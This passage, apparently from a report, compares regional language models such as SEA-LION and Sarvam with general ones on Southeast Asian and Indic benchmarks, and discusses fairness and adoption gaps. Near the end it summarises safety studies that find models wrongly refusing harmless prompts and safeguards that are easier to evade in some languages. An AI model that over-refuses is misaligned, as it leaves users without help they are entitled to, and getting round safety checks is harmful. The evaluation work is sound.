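|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | training from scratch |
| 2 | Llama 3 | continued pretraining |
| 3 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then post-training and merging |
| 3.5 | SEA-LION 3 | further post-training |
| 4 (August 2025) | Gemma 3 27B | about 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then post-training |
| 4, Qwen version (November 2025) | Qwen3-32B | 100 billion regional tokens, then post-training |
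| 4.5, Qwen version (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | distillation and merging only |
| 4.8 (September 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | 150 billion and 33.5 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then distillation and merging |

The SEA-LION team stopped training from scratch after the first version and has since changed its starting model for almost every new version. This lets the team benefit from improvements in general models, but it has to repeat the adaptation for each new starting model. The amount of continued pretraining has not grown steadily, and version 4.5 skipped it. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore* lists a version newer than 4.8, version 5 from November 2026, with models named after Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma.

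Version 4.8 offers a direct comparison with its starting models. These are the SEA-HELM scores before and after adaptation:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (before / after) | Nemotron 3 Super (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 / 10.6 | 5.0 / 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 / 61.8 | 66.9 / 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 / 65.9 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 / 62.1 | 68.7 / 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 / 33.1 | 21.8 / 56.4 |
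| Thai | 62.9 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 / 64.9 | 55.3 / 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 / 51.6 | 49.3 / 63.4 |

The larger model gained 14.1 points on average and the smaller one 4.7, although the larger one had less than a quarter as much continued pretraining. Its greater capacity may have helped, and so may its longer post-training run. The comparison covers only finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of each training stage.

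Performance in Filipino improved although the continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. AI Singapore attributes this to transfer from other languages and to general improvement. But the post-training data included Filipino, so direct training is at least as likely to explain the gain.

The Burmese gain is also narrower than it looks from the total, because the larger model became much better at answering questions about Burmese text but only slightly better at writing it. Its score rose from 2.3 to 43.5 for understanding Burmese and from 0 to 37.7 for cultural questions, but only from 14.6 to 15.7 for generating text.

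Some of the largest gains may come partly from better formatting. In Tamil, the larger model's score rose from 17.9 to 80.0 in understanding and from 0 to 65.6 in recognising unsafe content. According to AI Singapore, SEA-HELM extracts each answer from a marked part of the reply. A model that leaves out the marking can score zero on questions it answered correctly, and post-training can fix the formatting without improving the model's Tamil. Reading a sample of the old and new replies would show how often this happened.

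The adapted models also got worse at some tasks. The smaller model's score fell from 88.1 to 80.3 in Indonesian instruction following and from 56.7 to 45.8 in recognising unsafe content in Thai. The larger model's safety score fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino, although its overall score had improved in both languages.

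## Why regional models do not always beat general ones

The larger SEA-LION v4.8 model scores 14 points higher on average than the model AI Singapore started from, which shows that the training worked. But a clinic in Yangon can also choose Gemma, Qwen or a commercial model, and the gain over the starting model doesn't show whether SEA-LION is better than those.

Let $R$ be a regional model's score, $B$ its starting model's score, and $G$ the score of the best general model of similar size and date. Then

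$$R - G = (R - B) + (B - G)$$

A regional model can improve on the general model it was built from and still score below the best general model. This happens when the developers didn't start from the best general model, or a better one has come out since, and the gap is larger than the gain from regional training. For example, SEA-LION v3 9B was built from Gemma 2 9B, and regional training raised the arithmetic score on DEEPSEA's low-resource languages from 61.2% to 70.0%. The later Gemma 3 12B scored 77.2%, though the comparison is not quite even because it is a third larger.

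People who fund or build a regional model need to know $R - B$, while those who only want to use one need to know $R - G$.

### SEA-LION and Sailor2 against Gemma

For SEA-LION v4 27B, the two comparisons are almost the same. AI Singapore built it from Gemma 3 27B, which was also the strongest general open-weight model that Han and colleagues tested. These are the results for the eight low-resource languages:

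| Task | SEA-LION v4 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Sailor2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.8 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Science | 71.5 | 71.5 | 63.6 | 34.3 |
| Reading | 74.4 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 46.1 |
| Summaries | 28.8 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Translation errors (lower is better) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

SEA-LION leads in mathematics by four problems out of 2,000. Han and colleagues take its results as evidence that regional pretraining remains vital, but SEA-LION effectively ties with Gemma, the model it was built from, which suggests that it does well here because Gemma does. Sailor2 20B, another model for Southeast Asia, trails both 27B models on every task and roughly matches the smaller Gemma 3 12B only in mathematics and summaries.

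DEEPSEA has no questions about local customs or polite speech, so SEA-LION could be better than Gemma in ways that this benchmark can't detect.

The previous SEA-LION, version 3, gained much more. With 9 billion parameters, it came close to Gemma 2 27B, a general model three times its size. In mathematics, SEA-LION scored 70.0 and Gemma 71.4. They tied in science and translation, though Gemma led by 4 points in reading. The next table compares the gains from regional training with the gain from one new version of Gemma, again in the low-resource languages.

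| Change | Mathematics | Science | Reading | Summaries | Translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to SEA-LION v3 9B | +8.8 | +3.9 | +8.1 | +6.0 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B | +12.2 | +14.4 | +4.7 | +2.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B to SEA-LION v4 27B | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

Regional training improved reading and summaries more than Google's new version did, but improved mathematics, science and translation less. The first two rows aren't a strict comparison, because small models have more room to improve. But after Google released Gemma 3, a second round of regional training barely improved scores on these tests.

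### Burmese

Aung and colleagues tested nine SEA-LION models and the models those were built from. Three of the four authors work at AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, so the unfavourable results are especially believable.

| Starting model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.9 | 38.2 | +18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 17.9 | +9.4 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 40.9 | 49.6 | +8.7 |
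| Apertus 8B | 9.3 | 16.7 | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | 15.4 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.6 | 26.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 4B | 20.4 | 23.3 | +2.9 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | 30.3 | 30.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1 | 47.2 | −1.0 |

Most of the adapted models improved, but only the 32B Qwen version beat the unadapted Gemma 3 27B. The unadapted Gemma 3 12B scored 42.5, higher than the adapted Llama with almost six times as many parameters.

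The size of a gain can depend on which model is used as the baseline. Aung and colleagues report a gain of 5.0 points for the 32B Qwen version because they compare it with Qwen 3 32B. The adapted model's name suggests that it was built from Qwen 3 VL 32B, which also accepts images, and the gain over that model is 8.7 points. For translation alone, the gain is 19 points over Qwen 3 32B and 8 over Qwen 3 VL 32B.

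They also conclude that Southeast Asian data is especially effective for Llama models. However, general post-training is a simpler explanation for much of the largest gain, which was 18 points. Llama 3.1 70B scored zero on two of the seven tasks, which looks more like a problem with following the task's format than with Burmese. Tulu 3 70B, which adds general post-training to the same Llama model without a Southeast Asian focus, scored 56.8 and 34.5 on those two tasks and 35.1 overall. General post-training alone therefore produced about 15 of the 18 points. Among the 8B versions, Tulu gained only 2.5 points and SEA-LION gained 9.4, which is better evidence that the regional material itself helped.

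Reasoning before answering also raised the unadapted Qwen 3 32B's score from 44.6 to 52.4, above SEA-LION's Qwen version. A general Qwen 3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.5, higher than every SEA-LION model in the test. Reasoning takes extra time and tokens but requires no training.

SEA-LION v4.8 is harder to compare with current rivals because the scores AI Singapore published with it cover only NVIDIA's Nemotron models, not Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6. The smaller version 4.8 model averages 51.6 across seven languages, against 46.1 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer general model of the same size. On questions about local culture, however, it trails Lightning by 17 points in Thai and 12 in Vietnamese, although AI Singapore merged Lightning into it at the end of training. It leads by 15 points on these questions in Malay, so the better choice may depend on which language a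 buyer needs.

### Facts about India

The clearest example of a regional model losing to a general one is on IndicQuest v2, the test of curriculum facts about India. In August 2026, Jain and colleagues reported that Gemma 4 31B, a general model, beat the regional Sarvam 30B by 13.5 points in English and by 17.4 to 28.3 points in nine Indic languages.

Some of the published Indic scores can't be simple percentages of questions answered correctly. The paper reports that Gemma scored 69.3% on the test's 233 art questions in Assamese, but 161 correct answers would be 69.1% and 162 would be 69.5%. Gemma's art scores in Telugu, Odia, Sanskrit, Bengali and Tamil also don't match any whole number of correct answers. Across these six languages, its scores in all nine subjects rise and fall together almost exactly, which would be very unlikely with real answers. Averaging several runs could explain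 the odd percentages, but the paper doesn't mention multiple runs.

The scores for Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi pass this check for both models. Gemma leads by 28.3, 17.4 and 25.7 points in those languages, so both ends of the reported range still hold. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, reports a second run of the same benchmark, in which Gemma averages 61.8 and Sarvam 36.6 across Indic languages. The two papers share an author, Raviraj Joshi, so the second run isn't fully independent, but it makes a large Gemma lead hard to doubt.

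Jain and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B, a model from the same family as the winner, to judge the answers in their test. They therefore also scored the English answers by exact matching, which needs no judge, and Gemma still led by 37.3% to 27.7%. They didn't repeat this check in the Indic languages, where the judge also had to reject any answer in a different language from the question. If Sarvam sometimes answered Hindi questions in English, part of its deficit there would come from the reply language rather than missing facts.

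The two models also differ in design, but this explains little of the gap between their scores. Gemma 4 31B is a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while Sarvam 30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of them and so needs less computation than a dense model of the same size. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is also a mixture-of-experts model, with about 4 billion parameters active at a time, and it scored 57.6 in the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat run, 21 points above Sarvam 30B.

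### Where Sarvam leads

Sarvam's larger model, Sarvam 105B, does much better. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested an October 2026 version of it. The fairest comparison by size is with Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiVibe: usefulness | 83.0 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
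| IndiVibe: language and script | 79.7 | 48.0 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 71.1 |
| Indic Translation Bench, from English | 81.5 | 33.6 | 58.7 | 2.8 | 52.5 |
| IN22 general texts, from English | 47.1 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 17.2 | 48.7 |
| Following instructions | 82.9 | 61.1 | 85.0 | 45.5 | 83.3 |
| Facts about India, Indic languages | 51.2 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 36.6 | 57.6 |

Sarvam 105B beats Nemotron on every row except the one about facts. It beats Gemma 4 31B, which has less than a third as many parameters, on IndiVibe and one of the two translation tests shown. Sarvam 30B loses to Gemma 4 26B on every row.

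Sarvam AI itself published IndiVibe, a set of chat prompts, so the test may resemble the company's training material or reflect its own idea of a good answer. Bias in the judge is a less likely explanation for Sarvam's lead, since the judge was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which would more likely be biased towards Gemma, also a Google model.

Sarvam 30B also does unusually well on IndiVibe. On translated AlpacaEval prompts, the judge rated its usefulness at 3.0, below Qwen3 30B's 3.5, but on IndiVibe Sarvam scored twice as high as Qwen. IndiVibe may measure something that Indian users want and translated English prompts don't capture, or Sarvam may have trained its models on similar prompts. Testing both models on chat prompts from neither Sarvam nor Qwen's developer would help settle the question.

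Sarvam 105B leads Gemma by 23 points on Indic Translation Bench, whose creator the paper doesn't identify, but Gemma is slightly ahead on IN22 and WMT24++. Those two tests measure overlap with a human reference translation, while Indic Translation Bench uses a judge's score, so Sarvam may just translate more freely. Native speakers would have to compare the translations to find out.

Regional models can be better at replying the way the user writes, which matters in everyday chat. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Sarvam 30B replied to code-mixed messages mostly in English less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Sarvam 105B also scored slightly higher than Gemma for language and script on IndiVibe. A user who writes in mixed Hindi may prefer a model that does the same, even if its factual knowledge is slightly weaker.

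The strongest case for regional models comes from narrow tasks in small languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found that Sarvam-translate, with only 4 billion parameters, translated sentences from English better than Gemma 4 31B. In the 12 larger Indic languages, its chrF++ score averaged 52.9, against 50.7 for Gemma at its best setting. The gap was wider in six smaller languages, where Sarvam-translate averaged 38.8 and Gemma 30.2. In Bodo alone, Sarvam-translate scored 45.0 and Gemma at most 19.5.

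The same researchers used both general and specialist models to build their training corpus. Specialist translation models had done well on single sentences but didn't reliably handle whole documents with tables, code and equations, so they chose Gemma for the 12 larger languages. For the other 10, they used Indic Translate, a specialist model from Bodhan.

### Testing the explanations

A weaker starting model explains why the Llama versions of SEA-LION improved so much in Burmese but still scored below an unadapted Gemma. It can't explain why SEA-LION v4 tied with Gemma 3 27B, because v4 was built from that same Gemma model.

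*Less training or capacity* may explain part of Sarvam's deficit. From Sarvam 30B to 105B, the score on facts about India rose by 15 points in Indic languages, while the score on translated mathematics rose by only one. A larger model can store more facts, and mathematics scores were already near the ceiling. But Gemma 4 31B answers more of these factual questions correctly than Sarvam 105B with far fewer parameters, so size isn't the main problem. The amount of training computation could be, but neither paper reports it for either company's models.

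More continued pretraining did not guarantee larger gains for adapted models. SEA-LION v4 had more than twice as much as version 3, yet its gains on DEEPSEA were much smaller. A likely reason is that its base model, Gemma 3, had already learned from much of the public text in Southeast Asian languages.

*Narrow or translated training data* could explain the pattern of Sarvam's errors. In English, Gemma led Sarvam 30B by about 21 points on Indian art and culture but by less than 4 on science. A model trained on a rich collection of Indian writing would probably do best, relative to Gemma, on art and culture. Text translated from English would be more likely to leave gaps there. This is a guess, because Sarvam's training data isn't public.

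*Forgetting* explains little, if any, of SEA-LION v4's results. The model matched Gemma exactly in English mathematics and answered about eight fewer of 735 English science questions correctly. Sailor2 is a more likely case of forgetting. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5, and the 20B version scored 51.3% on the English science questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.2%. Some of this gap may come from a formatting problem rather than lost knowledge. Sailor2 20B also scored zero on five of Aung and colleagues' seven Burmese tasks, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone because the model scored reasonably well on translation.

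*Weak post-training* is a good explanation for some of Sarvam 30B's results. It solved 95.5% of the translated mathematics problems but followed all the instructions in only 45.5% of the instruction-following prompts. Its translation scores are very low even though Sarvam's 4B translator does well, so the 30B model probably often failed to return a plain translation. Sarvam's 105B model follows instructions almost as well as Gemma, so this weakness isn't inherent in Indic models. Better post-training would help less with the gap in factual knowledge, which remains in the 105B model.

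The evidence for *faster progress in general models* is strongest in Southeast Asia, where one new version of Gemma erased the advantage of the regionally adapted Gemma 3. The same thing may be happening in India. Between Nemotron 3 Super and 3.5 Super, the score on facts about India in Indic languages rose from 56.4 to 66.4, and the score on Indian exams from 82.5 to 90.1. NVIDIA plans to train future Nemotron models on its new Indic corpus. If other developers of general models do the same, regional developers will need material that isn't on the public web, such as local books, recordings and government records, to keep an advantage in data.

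Regional models can fail to beat general ones for different reasons, and a developer can start looking for the cause in the pattern of scores. Scores of zero and ignored instructions suggest a problem with post-training. A drop in English scores suggests forgetting. Scores equal to the starting model's suggest that the new training text added little that the test measures.

### Reasons other than scores

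A regional model can be the better choice even if it only performs as well as a general one. However, some of the usual reasons for choosing a regional model apply equally to general open-weight models.

A hospital whose privacy rules bar it from sending patients' messages to another company needs a model it can run on its own computers. The regional models Sarvam 105B and SEA-LION meet that need, but so does Gemma, a general model whose weights are also open.

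Local control is a stronger reason to build a regional model. A regional team can correct a wrong term for a disease or add a language that a global company considers too small. The work also gives a country people who know how to train models. But SEA-LION still depends on other developers to keep releasing strong open-weight models, because each new version starts from one. Sarvam is less dependent if it does its own pretraining, but it must then pay for the training that SEA-LION gets from its starting models.

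A local model's training data is not necessarily more open than a general model's. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat list the training data of two Indian models, Sarvam-1 and Param-2, as unavailable to the public. Their own corpus, which NVIDIA, a global company, helped make, is open. A university that wants to check what a model learned from would need to look at the release itself.

The cost of running a model depends on its tokeniser and how much memory it needs. A regional model with its own tokeniser may need far fewer tokens for the same text, but one that keeps its starting model's tokeniser saves no tokens. *Quantisation*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, can reduce the cost of either kind. The parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model need 64 GB of memory at 16 bits and about 16 GB at 4 bits. Aung and colleagues found that the 32B Qwen version of SEA-LION did about as well in Burmese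 at 8 or 4 bits as at full precision. Four-bit quantisation noticeably harmed some other models, especially those that reason before answering, so tests should use the version that will be deployed.

### Choosing a model

The following procedure is for an organisation that wants to use a model, not train one.

1. Write down the task, the languages and scripts, and any fixed limits, such as a budget or a rule that data must stay on site.
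2. Shortlist the best general model and the best regional model that meet those limits. For translation, add a specialist system. Use the newest version of each.
3. Use published scores to rule models out. Check who wrote each test and whether it measures the task.
4. Test the remaining models on the same real messages, with native speakers judging the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
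5. Try cheap improvements, such as clearer instructions, solved examples or reasoning before answering, and give every model the same chance.
6. If one model is clearly better, choose it unless the extra cost outweighs the benefit. If they tie, decide by cost, control and support.
7. Keep the test and repeat it when a new version of either model comes out.

Before funding more regional training, an organisation should also test the starting model. If the regional model only matches it, the money may do more good spent on new local text or better test questions.

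Suppose a tenants' advice office in Pune wants a model to draft replies in Marathi and in Marathi mixed with English. Messages contain personal details, so they must stay on the office's computers, and the office can only use open-weight models. It shortlists Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam 105B. It drops Sarvam 30B, which did worse than Gemma 4 26B on every test in the table above.

On IndicQuest v2's Marathi questions about Indian law, Gemma scored 47.4% and Sarvam 30B scored 26.9%. The paper has no result for Sarvam 105B. Even Gemma's score is far too low for legal advice from memory, so the office decides to put the relevant passage of rent law into every prompt. The model then relies less on remembered facts, so the quality of its Marathi matters more, which could favour Sarvam.

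Two advisers then judge replies to 400 past messages (the results from here on are invented). For 25 messages only Gemma's advice is correct, and for 22 only Sarvam's is. The difference is less than 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.7, so neither model is clearly more accurate. But 92% of Sarvam's replies suit the way the tenant wrote, compared with 82% of Gemma's. Gemma often answers a casual mixed-language message in formal Marathi.

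The office adds an instruction about tone and three sample replies to both prompts, then tests the two models on 400 new messages. Sarvam's replies now suit the tenant in 92.5% of cases and Gemma's in 90%. Sarvam alone succeeds on 24 messages and Gemma alone on 14, so the 95% interval for Sarvam's 2.5-point lead runs from −0.5 to 5.5 points. The models' advice is still about equally accurate.

At 8 bits per parameter, Gemma's parameters need about 31 GB and Sarvam's about 105 GB. Gemma fits on one 80 GB chip with room for the messages, while Sarvam needs two, so the office chooses Gemma. If the original 10-point difference in tone had remained, one more tenant in ten would have received an awkward reply, and the second chip might well have been worth its price.

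## How to judge whether the gap is unfair or harmful

The tenants' office in Pune could weigh a small difference in tone against the price of a chip. The decision is harder when one system serves several language communities and serves one of them much worse. Suppose an Indian state plans a public health chatbot in English, Hindi and Santali, which had about 7.4 million speakers in the 2011 census. Doctors and native speakers judge its answers to 1,000 questions in each language, with these invented results:

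| Per 1,000 questions | English | Hindi | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 950 | 930 | 780 |
| Wrong but harmless answers | 46 | 64 | 190 |
| Dangerous answers | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Running cost | $10 | $15 | $60 |

Whether it is unfair to launch this chatbot depends on what the state owes the speakers of each language.

### Five standards of fairness

Under *equal accuracy*, the chatbot should be right equally often in every language. Its accuracy is 2 points lower in Hindi than in English, which could be chance, and 17 points lower in Santali. This standard is easy to check with a parallel test, but it counts a wrong clinic opening time the same as a wrong dose of medicine.

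*Equal error harm* compares the damage that errors do to each group. Santali speakers get 4.4 times as many wrong answers as English speakers but 7.5 times as many dangerous ones, so the service looks worse by this standard. The state could reduce the number of dangerous answers without improving the model's Santali, by sending questions about doses, pregnancy and infants to a nurse. If this prevented 26 of the 30 dangerous answers, Santali speakers would get no more of them than English speakers, though they would still get far more useless ones. Even then the damage might be unequal, because someone who reads only Santali has fewer places to check a doubtful answer than an English speaker does.

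A *minimum standard* is a level the service must reach in every language, such as 900 correct answers and no more than 10 dangerous ones. English and Hindi pass, and Santali fails on both counts. Under this standard, differences between languages above the minimum don't matter. Choosing the level is hard because officials may be tempted to set it where the current model passes. The quality of the advice people can get now is a better guide to where the level should be.

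*Priority to the worst served* is mainly a rule for spending. Suppose the same budget could raise the number of correct answers per 1,000 questions from 930 to 950 in Hindi, or from 780 to 880 in Santali. With 900,000 Hindi questions a year and 50,000 Santali ones, improving Hindi yields 18,000 more correct answers and improving Santali yields 5,000. A state that counts every answer equally would improve Hindi. A state would improve Santali only if it gave a correct Santali answer more than 3.6 times the weight of a Hindi one, or if it always helped the worst-served group first. The number of Santali questions may also understate demand, because poor answers may discourage people from asking.

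*Equal price for equal service* concerns who pays the higher token costs. If users pay for what they use, Santali speakers pay six times as much for worse answers. If the state pays but limits spending to $1 per person, an English speaker gets 100 answers and a Santali speaker gets 16. Limiting the number of questions instead of the spending would let both get the same number of answers.

For a health service, the minimum standard is the most useful rule for deciding whether to launch in a language, provided it limits dangerous answers as well as total errors. Requiring equal accuracy would block the Hindi service over a difference that may not exist. But a minimum alone gives the state no reason to improve the Santali service once it passes, so the rule for spending still matters.

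### Making English worse

The state could make accuracy equal at once by moving everyone to a weaker model that gets 780 answers in 1,000 right. Santali speakers would gain nothing, and everyone else would get worse advice. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of argument the *levelling-down objection* to equality.

Defenders of equality can reply that it is one value among several. On this view, the weaker model is better in one respect but much worse overall, so the state shouldn't use it. Critics find it strange to call the weaker model better in any respect, because it is hard to name anyone who would benefit from the change. People who give priority to the worst served avoid this objection, since they see no value in a smaller gap unless Santali speakers benefit.

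The objection is weaker when people compete for the same thing. If the chatbot also books appointments at an overcrowded hospital, a better English service moves Santali speakers down the queue, so limiting that advantage would help them.

Holding back the English and Hindi versions until the Santali one passes would also give the developer a strong reason to finish it. However, a six-month delay would leave 450,000 Hindi questions unanswered, about 418,000 of which the chatbot would have answered correctly. The state could instead put similar pressure on the developer by withholding part of the payment until the Santali version passes.

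### When an unreliable service is worse than none

A service that is usually right can still do more harm than good if its errors are serious or it replaces something better. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers and $d$ the share of dangerous ones. Count the benefit of a correct answer as 1 and the harm of a dangerous one as $h$. If a share $a$ of users would otherwise have got advice worth $v$ from a health worker, the average net benefit per question is

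$$N = p - dh - av$$

Suppose a dangerous answer does 20 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and a quarter of users would, without the service, have got advice worth 0.9 as much as a correct answer. For English, $N = 0.95 - 0.08 - 0.225 = 0.645$. For Santali, $N = 0.78 - 0.60 - 0.225 = -0.045$, so the Santali service is slightly worse than no service, even though 78% of its answers are correct. Sending the riskiest Santali questions to a nurse would raise $N$ to about 0.475.

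The result depends heavily on $h$, which no language benchmark measures. With these numbers, the Santali service does more harm than good if $h$ is above 18.5. Doctors would have to estimate $h$ from the kinds of error they see.

$a$ can also change after the launch. If the state closes a telephone line because it now has a chatbot, more people lose a better source of advice. But if the state doesn't launch an official service, people can still use a commercial chatbot, which may be no better. The state should therefore compare its service with what Santali speakers would do without it.

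### Do people use AI less where their language has little data?

Most of the measured consequences concern how many people use AI. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies, which they grouped by the amount of web text in each one's dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource group used AI, compared with 21.3% in the others.

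Most of that difference is associated with other disadvantages. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues estimated that use was 2.1 percentage points lower in these countries, less than a fifth of the raw difference. This gap equals about 21% of the level of use there, with a 95% interval from 4% to 38%. With two of the three other methods they tried, the interval just included zero. They found no significant change in the gap between 2024 and 2025.

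The study suggests that language matters, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that language is an independent cause. The researchers didn't adjust for schooling or literacy, which could affect both the amount of text in a language and the use of chatbots. Their classification is also rough, because it puts Benin in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource group, although French is the official language of both. National figures also can't show whether Santali speakers use AI less than their Hindi-speaking neighbours.

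The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The gap of 12.1 percentage points is up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. It grew to 12.6 points in the following quarter, with use at 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's update.

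Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between North and South mainly to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital skills. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Assuming only internet users can use AI, roughly 31% of them do so in the North and 23% in the South. Internet access therefore explains a good part of the gap, but income, schooling, language and other causes may account for the several percentage points that remain.

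Microsoft also credits better support for local languages with some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia. But the multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites doesn't include Thai, Lao, Vietnamese or Khmer. Use also grew by 28% in Belarus and 26% in El Salvador, where most people speak Russian or Spanish, which models already handled well. The evidence is better for Japan and South Korea because the benchmark covers Japanese and Korean, although new models also improved in many other ways.

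Fast growth can also start from a low level. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported that Thailand had reached only 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026, compared with 64.3% in Singapore.

### Measured and predicted harm

Lower use isn't necessarily harmful. Someone who avoids an unreliable chatbot and asks a nurse instead may be better off. To show harm, researchers would have to find out what happened to people after they got a bad answer or no answer, and none of these adoption studies does that.

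Many claims of harm are predictions. In August 2026, Mahler wrote for the World Bank that AI models are often too inaccurate to be useful where information is hardest to get. The analysis behind this claim compares how many speakers and how many web pages each language has. It gives a good reason to expect worse service, but it does not measure the service or its effects.

ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) gives a widely reported example of how a translation error could harm a patient. A model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water", and a nurse who read that could miss the start of labour. The story doesn't identify a patient to whom this happened.

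Older translation software has caused documented harm. In 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". They released him a few hours later. This one case can't show how common such errors are, and the software was not a modern chatbot, but the case shows how a mistranslation can become serious when officials act on it before a speaker of the language checks the original.

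A health service could collect better evidence than this from its own records. Each time nurses corrected the chatbot's advice, they could note the language of the conversation and whether the patient had already acted on the advice. The service could then divide the number of corrections in each language by the number of conversations in that language to get a rate of real incidents, though this would miss patients who never spoke to a nurse.

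### Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals

Tests of safety behaviour can reveal risks before a launch, although they measure what models do and not what happens to users. Wrongful refusals matter as well as unsafe answers, because a parent who asks how to treat a child's diarrhoea and gets no advice may lose valuable time.

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Malay and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The share of acceptable replies was slightly lower in most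 languages than in English, but always within about 10–15% of the English figure.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other. The English replies often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. Reviewers saw the same pattern in Malay and Telugu.

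In every language, models that refused usually gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative, but reviewers of the Farsi replies found this information less useful than in English. Some Telugu replies had a different problem. For example, when asked in Telugu about a person's family, one model wrote a mostly meaningless passage that drifted into English. Such a reply gives no dangerous help, so a model can score high on safety in a language it can't write, but that score gives its users little reassurance.

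Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, covered 12 Indic languages, though not Santali. They wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them. Of these, 125 were harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered every prompt in every language, and GPT-4o labelled the replies. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

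| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |

A model that refuses often can still be unsafe. Mistral 7B had the highest refusal rate of the ten models but gave unsafe replies almost half the time. Refusals of the harmless control prompts are the most clearly wrongful. Across all the models and languages, between 4% and 9% of replies to these prompts were refusals, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, which would make it close to useless to a Punjabi speaker.

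The paper's main finding is that safety labels agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. A prompt counts as consistent only if all 12 translations get the same label, so small amounts of noise can make the figure this low even if the model behaves the same in every language. In the joint test by government institutes, the LLM judge and human reviewers disagreed on 15% of Telugu replies. If a judge mislabelled 15% of replies independently in each language, a perfectly consistent model would get 12 correct labels only $0.85^{12} \approx 14\%$ of the time.

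The labels also overlap. The guidelines for human reviewers, which mirror the judge's instructions, let a clear refusal count as either "safe" or "refusal", so two equally good replies can count as a disagreement. They also class incomplete replies as ambiguous, and the researchers cut off replies at 200 tokens. Replies in languages that need more tokens would be cut off sooner, which may explain some of the high ambiguity in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri provide good evidence that safety behaviour varies between languages, but 12.8% greatly overstates how often it changes in a way that matters to users.

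Both studies also warn that people can get round safeguards more easily in some languages than in others.

Many services add a safety filter, a separate model that checks requests and replies. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Each filter's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, which is high, up to 100, when the filter can catch most harmful text without flagging much harmless text. The table gives each filter's score for requests in English and, in brackets, the average change in score across the seven other languages.

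| Filter | General requests, translated | Local topics, written by native speakers | Requests to promote local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 (−2.6) | 98.9 (−0.8) | 65.2 (−5.5) |
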